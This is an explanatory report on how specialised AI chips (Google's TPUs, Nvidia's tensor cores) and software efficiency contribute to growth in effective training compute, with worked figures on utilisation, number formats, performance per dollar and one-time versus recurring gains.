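# Specialised AI chips and software efficiency as sources of growth in effective training compute

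## What effective compute is and how chips and software enter it

Effective compute is the computation used to train an AI model, weighted by how efficiently the training uses it. If researchers find a way to reach the same result with half the operations, each operation counts double from then on. The weighting is needed because the same number of operations produced a weaker model in 2012 than in 2019. OpenAI compares it to adjusting dollars for inflation.

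*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimates that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. The computation in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold over that period, and the number of operations needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell by a factor of 25. The estimate is the product of these two figures. Hernandez and Brown called it more speculative than the rest of their paper and suspected that 25 was too low. That factor comes from one image task, while many of the largest runs did something else, such as learning to play Go.

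### What a training run computes

A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in tables called matrices. To train a language model, a developer feeds it text in word fragments called tokens and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each next token slightly better. Each adjustment takes two passes. In the forward pass, the computer turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another to produce a prediction. In the backward pass, it works back from the prediction error through the same matrices to determine whether to raise or lower each parameter.

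The unit of this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. In the forward pass, each parameter requires two FLOP per token, one to multiply and one to add the result to a running sum. The backward pass requires four, because it needs two matrix products of the same size, one to compute the correction to the weight matrix and one to pass the error to the previous layer. The chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025) derives from this the rule of thumb that training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a total of 3.14 × 10²³.

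Nearly all of those operations belong to matrix multiplications. Doubling every dimension of two matrices increases the arithmetic eightfold but the data that the chip has to fetch only fourfold, so a chip multiplying large matrices does a lot of arithmetic with each number it fetches from memory. This property, which How To Scale Your Model calls extremely unusual, gives network designers a reason to keep relying on matrix multiplication and makes specialised chips worth building.

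### Chips, kernels and process nodes

An accelerator is a chip designed or adapted to run neural networks. The research institute Epoch AI lists more than 170, including graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), but excludes the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Accelerator speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and manufacturers quote the peak. With 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s and Google's TPU v6e at 910 trillion, according to *All About Rooflines*, another chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*.

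No training run keeps a chip at its peak all the time. A kernel, the program that carries out one operation on an accelerator, can only work on numbers that have arrived from memory. Google's TPU v5e can do about 240 operations in the time it takes to load one byte, so a kernel that does fewer per byte leaves the multiplication unit idle part of the time. Matrix multiplication exceeds this threshold once each copy of the model processes more than about 240 tokens together. A dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers element by element and adds up the results, does half an operation per byte however long the lists are, so its speed is always limited by memory.

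A process node is one generation of the manufacturing process used to make chips. Moore's law is the observation, first made by Gordon Moore in 1965, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace, for most of its history about every two years. According to *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel K. Moore, each new node made a chip's features about 30% smaller, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The manufacturer TSMC, in *Moore's Law is not Dead*, describes chip cost as directly proportional to area. At a given price per square millimetre, a denser node therefore provides more arithmetic units for the same money.

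Node names used to state an actual length on the chip. They stopped matching it in the mid-1990s (the "130-nanometre" node had 70-nanometre gates), so a smaller number no longer necessarily means a proportional gain. The improvement from one node to the next has also shrunk. According to TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, N2P, a variant of the 2-nanometre node that entered volume production in 2025, has 1.15 times the chip density of the earlier N3E. For A14, the next full node, TSMC promises about 20% more density than N2, with volume production in 2028. Paolo Gargini, who chairs an industry roadmap, told Moore that he expected lithography to reach its limit around 2029, after which manufacturers would have to stack transistors in layers.

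### The identity

Four factors make up the effective compute of a training run:

> effective compute = spending × peak operations per dollar × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is what the developer pays for chip time. The second factor is the number of operations each dollar buys. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the price of an H100 at about 30,000 dollars and its speed at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which comes to roughly 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar of purchase price. If the chip is used for four years, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁸ operations at peak speed, excluding the cost of power, networking and buildings.

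Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak rate that a training run achieves. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the operations in a run as the number of chips × the actual rate per chip × the run time in seconds, so anyone who knows the size of a model and the length of its training can work out utilisation. According to the LessWrong post, GPT-3 ran for 14.8 days on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, each with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. At peak, the chips could have done 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, but they did about a fifth of that.

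Algorithmic efficiency is the number of operations needed to reach a fixed level of performance in a base year, divided by the number needed with the current training method. Doubling any one factor in the identity doubles effective compute. In an example with invented but plausible values, 10 million dollars of chip time buys 4 × 10²⁵ peak operations. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the training method needs a third of the base year's operations, effective compute is 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

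The fourth factor is the hardest to define and measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute depends on the chosen measure of performance and is harder to measure than plain training compute. In the LessWrong post's example, a lab improves its training data with synthetic text that is mostly computer code, and the efficiency gain looks larger on a coding test than on a test of general knowledge. If a new method lets a model do something that the old method could not do at any scale, the ratio is infinite and therefore not useful. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a looser form that avoids some of these problems. One function converts dollars into operations, a second converts operations into performance, and both improve over time. The identity adds the assumption that a better method reduces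 the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

Chip makers mainly affect the second factor, while software affects the third and fourth. Chip makers use denser process nodes, and they specialise their designs to give more of the chip's area to the arithmetic that neural networks need. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

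The factors are not independent, because specialisation tends to lower utilisation. In *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020), Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues timed one layer of the language model BERT during training on V100 chips. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. The other 0.2% of operations took 39% of the time because they spend it moving data. If a new chip multiplied matrices ten times faster and changed nothing else, 100 seconds of work would take about 45 seconds (6 for matrix multiplication and 39 for the rest), so the layer would run 2.2 times faster. If the chip's price stayed the same, peak operations per dollar would rise tenfold, but utilisation would fall to about a fifth of its previous level. Even infinitely fast matrix multiplication would speed up this layer only 2.6 times.

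Number formats, the ways a chip stores a number in bits, involve both chips and software. A multiplier for shorter numbers needs less circuitry, and shorter numbers take less time to fetch, so a chip with the right circuits gains peak speed. The TPU v5e, for example, does about 394 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers and 197 trillion in a 16-bit format. But the training software has to keep rounding errors from spoiling the model, and if this takes extra training steps, algorithmic efficiency drops. Changing formats can also make utilisation misleading. If a run at 40% utilisation moves from a 16-bit to an 8-bit format and becomes 1.5 times faster on a chip whose peak speed doubles with the change, its utilisation falls to 30% of the new peak, although the run improved. Pilz and colleagues count formats under price-performance, while Hernandez and Brown leave gains from lower precision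 out of their algorithmic figure. Either convention works as long as each gain is counted in only one factor.

### Two kinds of software gain

Better software can use more of the chip's peak rate, or it can reach the same result with fewer operations. Ivanov and colleagues used more of the peak rate by merging neighbouring steps, so that the chip no longer wrote intermediate results to memory only to read them back, and by rearranging the data to suit the hardware. A layer of the language model BERT trained 1.30 times faster than in general-purpose frameworks, and the whole model 1.19 times faster, with no change to the network. These gains count as higher utilisation. Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic efficiency. They found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times fewer operations by 2019, and they deliberately excluded gains from better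 kernels and better use of the chip.

The distinction between utilisation and algorithmic efficiency matters because only utilisation has a known ceiling. A run at 40% utilisation can gain at most a factor of 2.5. The practical limit is about 2 because, according to How To Scale Your Model, the H100 usually reaches only 80 to 85% of its advertised peak even on favourable workloads.

Dollar figures don't separate the two kinds of software gain from each other or from gains in chips. Hernandez and Brown cite DawnBench, a public contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. In their own count, the number of operations needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold. The two figures cover different systems, so their ratio is not an exact measure of the other gains, but cheaper cloud services, newer chips and higher utilisation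 evidently accounted for much of the fall in cost.

Software of both kinds spreads faster than new hardware. *GATE* models this by assuming that a software improvement raises the value of every chip already in use, while a hardware improvement reaches only the chips that developers buy afterwards.

### Three meanings of "compound"

Writers on AI progress often say that gains from chips and software compound. They may mean any of three things.

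The most modest claim, that gains from different sources multiply, follows from the identity. A chip with ten times the useful speed, kernels that run 1.3 times faster and a training method that needs half the operations together give a factor of 26. This is the size of the total at one moment, not its growth over time. In logarithms, the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so if all the factors stop growing, the product does too. Multiplying also requires that each factor is counted only once. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) takes yearly growth rates from Epoch's dashboard of 5× for training compute, 1.37× for hardware efficiency and 3× for algorithmic efficiency. At these rates, effective compute grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3), because the 5× for training compute already includes the gain from better chips.

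A second, stronger claim is that a gain recurs. A one-time gain raises the level of effective compute once and cannot be repeated, while recurring gains add to its yearly growth rate. Each process node is a one-time improvement, but under Moore's law the gains recurred because new nodes kept arriving.

The strongest claim is that gains are self-reinforcing, meaning that one improvement makes the next come sooner or larger. According to OpenAI, this could happen because researchers can run more experiments with the same time and money when training takes fewer operations. But good ideas also tend to become harder to find, which works against this effect. Moore's law continued for decades, but Hernandez and Brown quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

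*GATE* expresses the difference in one equation. Let S be software efficiency and I the investment in software research:

> yearly growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here θ sets how productive research is at the start, λ sets how much extra investment helps, and the exponent φ sets how past progress affects further progress. If φ is positive, past progress makes further progress harder, and only rising investment keeps the growth rate up. If φ is zero, constant investment gives constant growth. If φ is negative, progress reinforces itself, and growth speeds up even with constant investment. The model uses the same form for hardware, and it can add a ceiling that slows growth as efficiency approaches a maximum. With a ceiling at 10,000 times the starting level, growth has dropped to half its unconstrained rate by the time efficiency reaches 100 times the starting level, which is halfway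 to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose specialised circuits give a one-time tenfold gain in training efficiency, which designers achieve evenly over ten years. The tenth root of ten is 1.26, so effective compute grows 26% a year for those ten years and then stops growing. The table compares this with a gain that continues at 26% a year and with a self-reinforcing gain that starts at the same rate (the equation above with φ = −0.1, constant investment and no ceiling).

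| Year | One-time tenfold gain | Recurring gain, 26% a year | Self-reinforcing gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 15 | 10 | 32 | 69 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 480 |

A trend line fitted in year ten gives growth of 26% a year for both the one-time and the recurring gain, and fits both perfectly. More measurements from the same decade would not help tell them apart, but assuming the wrong one would put a forecast for year 20 off by a factor of ten. The self-reinforcing gain is only 7% ahead after five years. That lead would be hard to detect in real data because estimates of growth are uncertain. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%.

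To tell a one-time gain from sustained growth, an analyst has to know what produces the gain and how far it can go. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and a number format cannot shrink below one bit. But each of these limits applies to only one source of gains. Designers may find another one-time gain when the first runs out, and if they find them often enough, growth would continue at the same rate.

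## Google's TPUs from 2015 to 2026

Google has designed eight generations of TPU since 2013. If specialisation gives only a one-time gain, performance should have jumped with the first TPU and then grown at about the same pace as other accelerators'. If specialisation also speeds up later improvement, TPUs should have kept improving faster than other accelerators.

### The systolic array

Every TPU does most of its arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. The grid saves power by avoiding memory reads. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains that reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic does.

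The first TPU's array has 256 rows and 256 columns of cells. It multiplies inputs by a matrix of weights, as the parameters in a layer are also called, in four steps:

1. The chip loads one weight into each cell, where it stays.
2. Inputs enter from the left, one for each row. Each row starts one clock cycle after the row above it.
3. In every cycle, a cell multiplies its input by its weight and adds the product to the sum arriving from the cell above. It then passes the new sum down and the input on to the right.
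4. Finished sums leave the bottom row and go into a separate memory.

Suppose an array of four cells holds the weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row, and the inputs are 5 and 6. In the first cycle, the top left cell multiplies 5 by 1 and passes the result, 5, down. In the second cycle, 6 enters the bottom left cell, which multiplies it by 3 and adds the 5 from above to get 23. In the same cycle, the input 5 moves right to the next cell, which multiplies it by 2 and passes 10 down. In the third cycle, 6 moves right to the last cell, which multiplies it by 4 and adds the 10 from above to get 34. The chip has read each input once and used it twice. The next pair of inputs can start in the second cycle, because the top left cell is free again.

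In the full array, each input is used in 256 multiplications. Once data fills the array, the chip does 65,536 multiplications and as many additions per cycle but reads only 256 inputs. A chip that fetched both numbers for every multiplication would need 131,072 reads per cycle. At 700 million cycles a second, the array reaches 92 trillion operations a second.

Loading new weights takes another 65,536 reads, so it is worthwhile only if many inputs pass through before the next change. These reads also limit how large the array can usefully be. When Jouppi and colleagues modelled a 512 × 512 array, average speed fell slightly. One of their networks uses a 600 × 600 matrix of weights, which the 256 × 256 array covers in nine steps and 18 microseconds. The 512 × 512 array needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds, and the weights fill only about a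 third of the cells.

### The first TPU

In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition with neural networks would force the company to double its data centres. It set out to build a chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and took 15 months from the start of design to deployment in 2015. The chip ran only inference, the use of a model after training, and Google bought GPUs for training.

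The chip's design could be simple because it was built for inference. The array multiplied 8-bit integers, and according to Jouppi and colleagues, an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. The designers left out the circuits that ordinary processors use to predict and reorder upcoming work. Control logic took up 2% of the chip, while the array and its main data buffer took up more than half.

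The engineers compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell server processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU, both in use in Google's data centres at the time. They ran six production networks, each with 5 to 100 million weights, that together represented 95% of Google's inference demand. On average, weighted by how much Google used each network, one TPU was 29 times as fast as one Haswell chip and 15 times as fast as one of the two chips on a K80 card. The TPU matched the GPU on one network for processing sequences and was 60 times as fast on a simpler network. Per watt, TPU servers did 14 to 16 times as much work as K80 servers, or 25 to 29 times as much when the host processors' power was excluded.

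The TPU and the K80 were both made on a 28-nanometre process, so the gain came from design rather than Moore's law. But much of it would not carry over to training. The TPU's peak speed is 33 times the K80's 2.8 trillion operations a second, but the TPU figure is for 8-bit numbers and the K80 figure is for 32-bit numbers. Multiplying each chip's speed by its bit width cuts the ratio to about 8.

The TPU also benefited from the response times that Google's developers required, a constraint that does not apply to training. One application of the most heavily used type of network had to deliver 99% of its answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the K80 GPU had to process inputs in groups of 16 instead of 64, which held it to 37% of its top throughput, while the TPU reached 80% of its own. The TPU was 16.7 times as fast as the GPU under the limit, compared with 7.7 times when both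 ran at full throughput.

Slow memory also limited the first TPU's speed. The chip averaged 23% of its peak speed, and reached only 3% on the network where it was no faster than the GPU. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the faster type of memory used in the K80 would have made the TPU 2.6 times as fast, taking an unweighted average across the six networks and excluding time spent on the host processor. Google later switched to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. TPU v2 could read about 600 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with 34 for the first TPU.

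### From TPU v2 to Ironwood

TPU v2 (2017) was the first TPU for training, which needs floating-point numbers. It used BF16, a 16-bit format, and peaked at 45 trillion FLOP/s. The first TPU peaked at 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is slightly more than v2 when each figure is multiplied by its bit width, even though v2 was made on a newer process node.

*Google TPUs Series*, an online slide series, lists dates and peak speeds from Google's documentation for the training chips up to Ironwood, the seventh generation. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives only a 4-bit peak speed for Ironwood's successor, the TPU 8t. The last row of the table estimates the 16-bit peak as a quarter of that, assuming that speed halves each time the number width doubles.

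| Chip | Year | Process node | 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | Yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 16 nm | 45 | |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 16 nm | 123 | 173% |
| TPU v4 | 2020 | 7 nm | 275 | 50% |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | undisclosed | 459 | 19% |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 2024 | undisclosed | 918 | 100% |
| Ironwood (v7) | 2025 | undisclosed | 2,300 | 151% |
| TPU 8t | 2026 | TSMC N3 family | about 3,150 (inferred) | 37% |

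From v2 to Ironwood, peak speed rose 51-fold in eight years, or 64% a year. The growth rate depends heavily on which chips are compared. It is 52% a year from v3 to Ironwood and 47% from v2 to v5p. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, advertises Trillium as having 4.7 times the peak speed of its predecessor, the v5e, a cheaper chip from 2023. Trillium has twice the peak speed of the v5p, the top model of that year.

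Part of the growth came from making chips larger. With Ironwood, Google began to assemble its training chips from chiplets, smaller pieces of silicon that share a package, so one chip can contain more circuitry. Measuring performance per watt partly corrects for chip size. insideHPC's *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU* (2025) reports Google's figure that Ironwood is nearly 30 times as power-efficient as its first cloud TPU, the v2. A Google chart in the same article expresses growth since v2 in FP8 operations, although v2 had no 8-bit floating-point format. If the efficiency figure also counts FP8 operations for Ironwood, the gain at equal numerical precision is about 15-fold, or 40% a year from 2017. An Ironwood chip would then draw about 3.4 times as much power as a v2 (51 ÷ 15).

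Memory speed grew more slowly than arithmetic speed. From v2 to Ironwood, the rate at which a chip can read its main memory rose about 12-fold, to 7,370 gigabytes a second. To run at peak speed, a v2 had to do about 75 BF16 operations for each byte it read, while Ironwood has to do about 310. By the same calculation, the 8t has to do about 480, partly because its memory is 11% slower than Ironwood's. Some of the growth in peak speed is therefore hard to turn into faster training.

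The record of TPU performance fits a one-time jump better than permanently faster growth. Control logic took up only 2% of the chip area in both the first TPU and v2, so removing more of it could free almost no space. Later TPUs gained from newer manufacturing processes, more silicon and more power per chip, all of which are available to other chip makers. They also did not improve faster than GPUs. By Epoch AI's figures, performance rose roughly 200-fold from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300 over about nine years, or about 80% a year. That rate includes a one-time gain from the specialised matrix circuits Nvidia added after the P100, whereas TPUs had their equivalent gain before 2017.

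### Separate chips for training and inference

Specialising further, with separate chips for training and inference, may bring a second one-time gain. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that earlier generations had roughly alternated between the two. Google's labels are not a reliable guide to what each chip can do. Google introduced Ironwood as its first TPU designed specifically for inference, although the 2015 chip could only run inference and the TPU v4i of 2020 was also an inference chip. The product page now recommends Ironwood for large-scale training too.

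In April 2026, Google announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the company anticipated the growth in inference several years earlier, because chips take much longer to develop than software. A chip shared between training and inference has to include circuits that only one of them uses, and these take up area and power even when idle.

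The 8t and 8i differ mainly in their balance of arithmetic and memory. In FP4, a 4-bit format, the 8t peaks at 12.6 quadrillion FLOP/s and the 8i at 10.1. The 8i has a third more main memory, reads it 32% faster and has three times as much on-chip memory. A model that generates text one token at a time repeatedly fetches its weights and stored context, so memory speed limits it. Training processes many tokens together, so it does more arithmetic per fetch.

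The 8t and 8i also use different networks. The 8t keeps the torus of earlier TPUs, a grid in which the chips at each edge connect to those at the opposite edge. This suits training, where chips exchange data mostly with their neighbours. In the 8i, any chip may need to reach any other, so a new layout cuts the longest route between 1,024 chips from 16 hops to seven.

According to Gupta and Mugazambi, Google enlarged the unit in the 8t that handles operations other than matrix multiplication, so that more of them can run at the same time as the systolic array. The change addresses a problem that Ivanov and colleagues measured on GPUs, the time lost on these operations. If it works as described, it raises utilisation rather than peak speed.

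Google has published no comparison between the 8t and a general-purpose TPU on the same process node, so outsiders cannot tell how much the split itself contributed. Google claims that the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar in large-scale training and up to twice its performance per watt. Its engineers do not explain how they calculated the 2.7 figure. The 8t's peak FP4 throughput is 2.73 times Ironwood's peak FP8 throughput. This may be a coincidence, but the claim would follow if the two chips cost the same and Google counted a 4-bit operation as equal to an 8-bit one.

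In November 2026, Google announced two more systems, the TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max, and said that TPUs had nearly 100 customers (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The 8tx is for confidential inference and small-scale training. It combines the 8t's silicon with the 8i's network layout, and uses AMD host processors instead of Google's own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Google calls it a new system rather than a new chip (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems*). Because it reuses the 8t's silicon, the 8tx adds no new point to the trend in chip speed. After the announcement, Google Cloud still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", so the figures for the 8t are specifications that have not yet been independently measured.

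### What "nearly 3x" per pod means

Google's main claim for the 8t is that it delivers "nearly 3x" the compute performance per pod of the previous generation, Ironwood. A pod is a group of TPUs that work as one machine over a fast dedicated network. An 8t pod reaches 121 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s here) and an Ironwood pod reaches 42.5, a ratio of 2.85.

The two figures use different number formats. An 8t pod has 9,600 chips, and at 12.6 quadrillion FLOP/s each, they come to 121 exaflops in FP4. Ironwood's 42.5 exaflops are in FP8, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU*, from 9,216 chips at 4.614 quadrillion each. Gupta and Mugazambi write that native FP4 doubles the throughput of the 8t's matrix unit. Its FP8 peak should then be 6.3 quadrillion FLOP/s, and the ratio breaks down into three factors:

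> 2.85 ≈ 1.04 (more chips) × 1.37 (faster chips at equal width) × 2 (narrower numbers)

At equal bit width, the gain per pod is therefore about 1.42. The 4% from additional chips counts as spending in the identity for effective compute, not as an efficiency gain, because Google has to build and pay for those chips.

This result assumes that the doubling is from FP8 to FP4, which Google's engineers imply but do not state, as they give no FP8 peak for the 8t. The 8i's figures give some reason for doubt. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives 11.6 exaflops in FP8 for a pod of 1,152 chips. That is 10.1 quadrillion FLOP/s per chip, which Google's engineers list as the 8i's FP4 peak. Either the 8i gains no speed from FP4, or one of the labels is wrong. If the 8t also ran FP8 at its full 12.6 quadrillion FLOP/s, the whole factor of 2.85 would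 be a gain at equal number width, but native FP4 would then not double the chip's throughput.

The speedup a training run gets from 8t depends on how much of the run can use 4-bit numbers (FP4). ServeTheHome notes that not all functions map to FP4. If half the operations ran in FP4 and half in FP8, both at peak speed, an 8t pod would be about 1.9 times as fast as an Ironwood pod running in FP8.

ServeTheHome also reports Google's statement that it has increased performance a million-fold over the years. The article gives no baseline, but the 121 exaflops of an 8t pod is 1.3 million times the 92 trillion operations a second of a single first-generation TPU. If Google meant this comparison, the number of chips accounts for a factor of 9,600 and the speed of each chip for a factor of 137. A factor of two in the 137 comes from using numbers half as wide. The remaining factor of about 68 over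 11 years is equivalent to growth of 47% a year.

### Performance per dollar and Nvidia's margin

Peak speed matters for effective compute only in relation to price. Epoch AI estimates the performance per dollar of all AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, covering 24 models:

> performance per dollar = sum of (peak speed × bit width × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The estimate of 49% growth a year comes from a trend line through these 12 quarters, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI calculated its confidence interval by resampling the same quarters, which include just one change of generation, so the interval does not account for the possibility that the next generation brings a smaller improvement.

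Google's TPU v6e has the highest performance per dollar of any chip in the data, at 5.88 times that of an H100 in late 2025. It made up less than 3% of spending in that quarter, so it had little effect on the average. The advantage comes entirely from its lower price, since the v6e's peak 16-bit performance is about 7% below the H100's. If an H100 costs 26,000 dollars, the 5.88 ratio implies that a v6e costs about 4,100 dollars.

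Epoch AI's price for the H100 is what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google did not sell TPUs during this period, so Epoch AI instead estimates what they cost Google by adding the cost of the parts to the profit of Broadcom, which helps design the chips and has them made.

Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* puts Nvidia's reported gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, at 75%. If the H100 had the same margin, each chip cost about $6,500 to produce and sold for four times as much. Pricing it at production cost would then cut the v6e's advantage by a factor of four, from 5.88 to about 1.5. This result is rough because the 75% is an average over everything Nvidia sells. The advantage would be 1.8 if the H100's margin were 70%, and 1.2 if it were 80%.

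Even the remaining factor of 1.5 does not measure the quality of the TPU's circuits. The v6e's price includes Broadcom's profit, and if that profit were half the price (a figure invented for illustration), the v6e's advantage in production cost would double to about 3. However, Epoch AI's measure does not account for memory, and the v6e has 32 gigabytes of main memory while the H100 has 80.

Avoiding Nvidia's margin increases Google's effective compute, because each dollar buys more operations. The gain happens only once, since a company that already buys at cost has no further margin to avoid. Outside customers may benefit little from it. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Google rents out the v6e at 2.70 dollars per chip-hour. At that price, about nine weeks of continuous rental covers the estimated cost of the chip itself, excluding electricity,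 networking and buildings.

In Google's own benchmarks, a rented v6e has roughly four times the price-performance of a rented H100 on language models. If both chips reached the same share of their peak performance, that ratio would require an H100 price of about $11.60 an hour, so a customer who can rent H100s for less would gain less from using the v6e. Google has also begun to sell TPUs directly. Epoch AI's data does not yet include those sales, and when it does, their prices will include Google's margin.

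The measure multiplies speed by bit width, so it also leaves out any gain from narrower number formats. Ironwood does 2.3 quadrillion operations a second in BF16, which uses 16 bits, and 4.6 quadrillion in FP8, which uses 8, so its value on the measure is the same in both formats. A developer who can train in FP8 instead of BF16 gets twice as many operations per dollar spent on Ironwood chips, on top of the 49% a year.

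## Nvidia's tensor cores and the limits of specialisation

Google designed the TPU around matrix multiplication, whereas Nvidia added a matrix unit, the tensor core, to its general-purpose graphics processors in 2017, alongside their ordinary arithmetic circuits. These GPUs can therefore do the same arithmetic with or without tensor cores, which makes it easier to see how much specialisation contributes and how much more it could add.

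### One instruction for 64 multiplications

Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. These steps can take far more energy than the arithmetic. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gives an extreme case in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). One instruction on an ARM processor core takes about 250 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), of which a 16-bit addition accounts for 0.032 pJ. GPUs have simpler control circuits, and Dally puts their overhead at 30 pJ per instruction.

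A tensor core does more arithmetic per instruction. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the first version multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and added a third matrix to the result, at 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle. The total is 64 because each of the 16 numbers in the product matrix is the sum of four multiplications. The unit uses each of the 32 numbers in the two input matrices four times, whereas 64 separate instructions would have to fetch 128 inputs. The TPU's systolic array saves energy through the same kind of reuse, on a larger scale.

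Dally compares four GPU instructions, from a single multiply-add to a whole matrix operation:

| Instruction | What it computes | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead as listed by Dally |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA | One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% |
| HDP4A | A sum of four 16-bit products | 6 pJ | 500% |
| HMMA | A 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 22% |
| IMMA | An 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 16% |

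An HFMA instruction uses 31.5 pJ to do 1.5 pJ of arithmetic, or 21 times the energy of the arithmetic alone. For HMMA, the matrix instruction, Dally's figure implies a ratio of 1.22. HMMA therefore uses about 17 times less energy per unit of arithmetic (21 ÷ 1.22). Removing all the remaining overhead would reduce energy use by at most another factor of 1.22.

The ceiling should probably be slightly higher, because an overhead of 30 pJ is 27% of 110 pJ. The listed 22% is close to the overhead's share of total energy (30 ÷ 140), as is the 16% for IMMA, so the last two rows seem to define overhead differently from the first two. If overhead is measured relative to the energy used for arithmetic in every row, the gain so far is 16.5 and the ceiling is 1.27.

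Later tensor cores multiply larger matrices, which moves them closer to that ceiling. If an instruction did four times as much arithmetic as HMMA with the same 30 pJ of overhead, the overhead would fall from 27% to 7% of the arithmetic energy, and the energy per operation would fall by a factor of 1.19. The earlier fourfold increase in arithmetic, from HFMA to HDP4A, reduced it by a factor of 3.5. Dally's energy figures are for a 45-nanometre process, older than any chip with tensor cores, and he assumes the same overhead for every instruction, so the exact ceiling is uncertain. But the overhead is already small relative to the arithmetic, so reducing it further would save little energy.

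The gain in speed on real chips was smaller than 17-fold. In Epoch AI's data, the V100, the first GPU with tensor cores, peaks at about 31 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 (a 16-bit floating-point format) on its ordinary cores and 125 trillion on its tensor cores, which is four times as fast. On the H100 of 2022, the tensor cores are more than seven times as fast. Ordinary GPU cores can process 16-bit numbers in pairs, which already halves the instruction overhead and may partly explain the smaller gain. Chip area and clock speed also limit a chip's speed, however much energy it saves.

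Other companies could copy the idea, and AMD added matrix units to its datacenter GPUs in 2020 and Intel in 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that Nvidia's best GPU of 2017 had 5.1 times the FP16 speed of AMD's best, but by 2025 AMD's best was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. Nvidia's early start gave it a temporary lead in this measure, as one would expect if matrix units give each chip maker a one-time gain.

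### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally attributes a thousandfold rise in the inference speed of a single Nvidia chip over ten years to four causes. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), he extended the comparison to the B200, the flagship of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and reported a 5,000-fold rise over twelve years. Both comparisons start with the K20X of 2012.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
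|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Process node | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Die size | not listed | 2× |
| Product of the factors | 1,000× | 4,800× |

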